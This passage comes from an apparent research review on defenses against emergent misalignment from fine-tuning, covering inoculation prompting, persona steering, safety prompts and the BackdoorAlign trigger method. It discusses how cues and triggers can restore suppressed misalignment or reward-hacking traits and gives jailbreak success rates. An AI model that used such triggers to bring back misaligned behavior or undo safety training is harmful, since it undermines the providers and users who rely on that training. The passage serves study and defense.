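Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a model of this kind on training that encouraged replies to be both playful and brief. When instructed to be brief during training, the language model learned almost no brevity but almost as much playfulness as it did without the instruction. They also observed a case in which the instruction produced more of the trait than the training called for. Their model predicts a negative effect in such a case.

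For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code and on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. It also worked on a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which had made the model misaligned despite containing nothing harmful. The models kept the narrow behavior they had learned from each dataset. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no effect.

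Tan and colleagues suggest that a model normally infers malicious intent from the bad replies and shifts its default character to match. The instruction provides another explanation for the replies, because an evil assistant would be expected to give them. This fits the idea that training examples provide evidence about who is speaking. But inoculation also works on speaking Spanish, which isn't a moral trait, and the equation above applies to any behavior that an instruction can produce.

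### The inoculated trait can return

A model trained this way may learn to show the trait only when prompted to. Tan and colleagues found that various instructions could bring broad misalignment back, including "You write secure code," which is an instruction to do the opposite of the bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets, where the triggers included the original instruction, harmless ones with a similar form, and ones with the opposite meaning. Misalignment was lower but still present when the model itself generated the training replies or when the replies included written reasoning.

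*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a variant that uses an invented token to mark bad behavior. Every cue tested increased misalignment. Instructions that negated the token often did too, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict which prompts will restore the suppressed behavior. The prompts that restored it most strongly produced hidden states closer to those from the inoculation instruction.

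A provider could try to remove the trigger with further training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that records an inoculated model's replies without the instruction, then trains the model to give the same replies when the instruction is present. This targets the known trigger, but a provider also needs to test paraphrases and indirect cues.

Inoculation is therefore better suited to preventing accidental misalignment than to stopping a deliberate attack. The provider has to add the instruction during training, and a customer who can set the model's instructions afterwards could restore it.

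### Steering toward a bad trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors, applies the same principle to activations. The provider adds the vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies some of the trait, training doesn't have to build as much of it into the weights.

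In their later version, Kaczér and colleagues tested this on the same four kinds of bad data. With the medical data, a vector of strength 1 reduced broad misalignment from 19.8 to 2.5 percent without reducing the narrow behavior. The legal data needed a strength of 5 to reduce broad misalignment from 25.3 to 1.0 percent, and the narrow behavior also fell, from 22.7 to 3.9 percent. With the code data, strength 1 lowered broad misalignment to 0.7 percent but made more than half of the general replies incoherent. On the Faroese task, steering at strength 5 raised accuracy from 40.7 to 48.9 percent, averaged over five runs, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

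Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, come closest to testing whether protecting one trait also protects refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) and varied the strength of that trait's vector from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for hallucination. Attack success is the percentage of HarmBench's harmful requests that drew harmful replies, and the last column shows how strongly the model still hallucinated, from 0 to 100.

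| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

Most of the safety improvement came at steering strengths up to 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96 on every model. Steering against hallucination therefore restored safe behavior toward harmful requests while hardly changing hallucination itself. Coherence and general knowledge also stayed about the same, so a provider who tested only these three measures would have missed the effect on safety.

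Honesty and refusal didn't recover together, which counts against reading this result as evidence that they belong to one character. The hallucination vector may partly represent the difference between answering and declining, since a model that doesn't invent facts has to admit when it doesn't know. Training on made-up answers also teaches a model to answer every question, which could weaken refusal for the same reason that training on everyday instructions does. Tang and colleagues didn't test a random vector of the same length, which would have shown whether the trait mattered.

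Sycophancy, by contrast, can fall substantially without refusal improving. On Llama, steering reduced the trait to 27.9, but attack success on HarmBench rose slightly, from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success started and ended at 48 percent, while compliance with unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42 to 59 percent. These are single runs without confidence intervals, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the results give little support to the idea that protecting one part of the character protects all of it.

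### Prompts that bring safety back

Some refusal defenses also rely on context. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, proposed fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used. They tested this on Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with training data that included school mathematics and medical conversations. The method significantly reduced the unsafe behavior that fine-tuning caused. Because the safety prompt makes the context different from the one in training, less of the damage may carry over.

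BackdoorAlign, from *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), turns a technique for attacking models into a defense. The provider mixes safety examples into the customer's data and puts a secret trigger t in each one. The combined loss is

α · E[ −log p(safe reply | t, harmful request) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p(customer's reply | customer's prompt) ]

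Later, the provider adds the trigger to users' prompts without their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues compared this with mixing in safety examples that had no trigger. The two losses are otherwise the same, so the comparison is a useful control. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples. After five passes over the data, attacks succeeded 10.0 percent of the time with the trigger and 25.4 percent without it. After twenty passes, the figures were 46.3 and 64.7 percent. The trigger also helped on the Mistral and Qwen models. Tying safety to a distinctive context therefore made it more durable, though protection still faded with training.

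When a prompt restores safe behavior, fine-tuning can't have erased everything the model needs to behave safely. It may have suppressed a disposition that still exists. However, a safety prompt is an instruction, and a model can follow it without recovering its old character. As a control, researchers could give the same prompt to a model trained to follow instructions but not for safety. BackdoorAlign is weaker evidence that the original disposition survived, because the provider trains the model on new safety examples during the customer's fine-tuning.

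### A stable character or a role for the occasion

Context can make a damaged model behave safely again or an apparently repaired one misbehave, so the probability of each persona has to depend on the prompt. The earlier formula treated it as fixed for a given model. If the assistant persona were fully stable, its probability would stay close to 1 in every context. Dubiński and colleagues describe the models they trained as having "conditional personas." In these models, the assistant persona's probability seems to have stayed high for ordinary questions and fallen when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

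A simpler explanation is that the model links certain prompts with bad replies, as it would with any backdoor. The importance of wording favors this explanation, because an instruction to write secure code brings out the same character as one to write insecure code. That should not happen if the model were choosing a role to suit the prompt's meaning. But the restored behavior is broader and more extreme than anything in the training data, which a link to particular bad replies doesn't explain. A superficial cue therefore seems able to switch on a broad character.

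This evidence suggests that, at least after fine-tuning, the assistant is more like the model's usual role than a fixed character. It doesn't show how stable that role was before fine-tuning, because the models that misbehaved in response to a cue had all been trained on bad examples, often thousands of them, and that training may have made their behavior depend on context.

### Defenses that nobody has scored on character

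The most useful missing comparison would measure honesty, sycophancy and concern for the user in models that already have a refusal defense. The main tests of Vaccine, Booster, Lisa and the frozen-layer methods measured little beyond harmful replies, refusal and task performance. Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment but not how often their defended models still refused harmful requests. None of their four defenses is specific to refusal, so their success doesn't show that protecting refusal protects anything else.

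Defenses that act more directly on refusal would test this better. Constraining the first five tokens should do little against subtly bad medical advice, since such advice can begin the same way as good advice. Lu and colleagues' anchors hold the final hidden state in place only on harmful prompts. If either method still prevented emergent misalignment, refusal and the wider character would probably share a mechanism. If the model kept refusing but became dishonest, that would strengthen the case for a separate refusal mechanism.

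Refusal defenses also need tests whose prompts contain cues from the training data. A model trained with Lisa on film reviews and harmful answers might refuse a plain harmful request but comply when the same request is formatted like the customer's examples.

Researchers could start by running existing tests of honesty and sycophancy on models they have already fine-tuned on harmful data, with and without a refusal defense. They could use both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.
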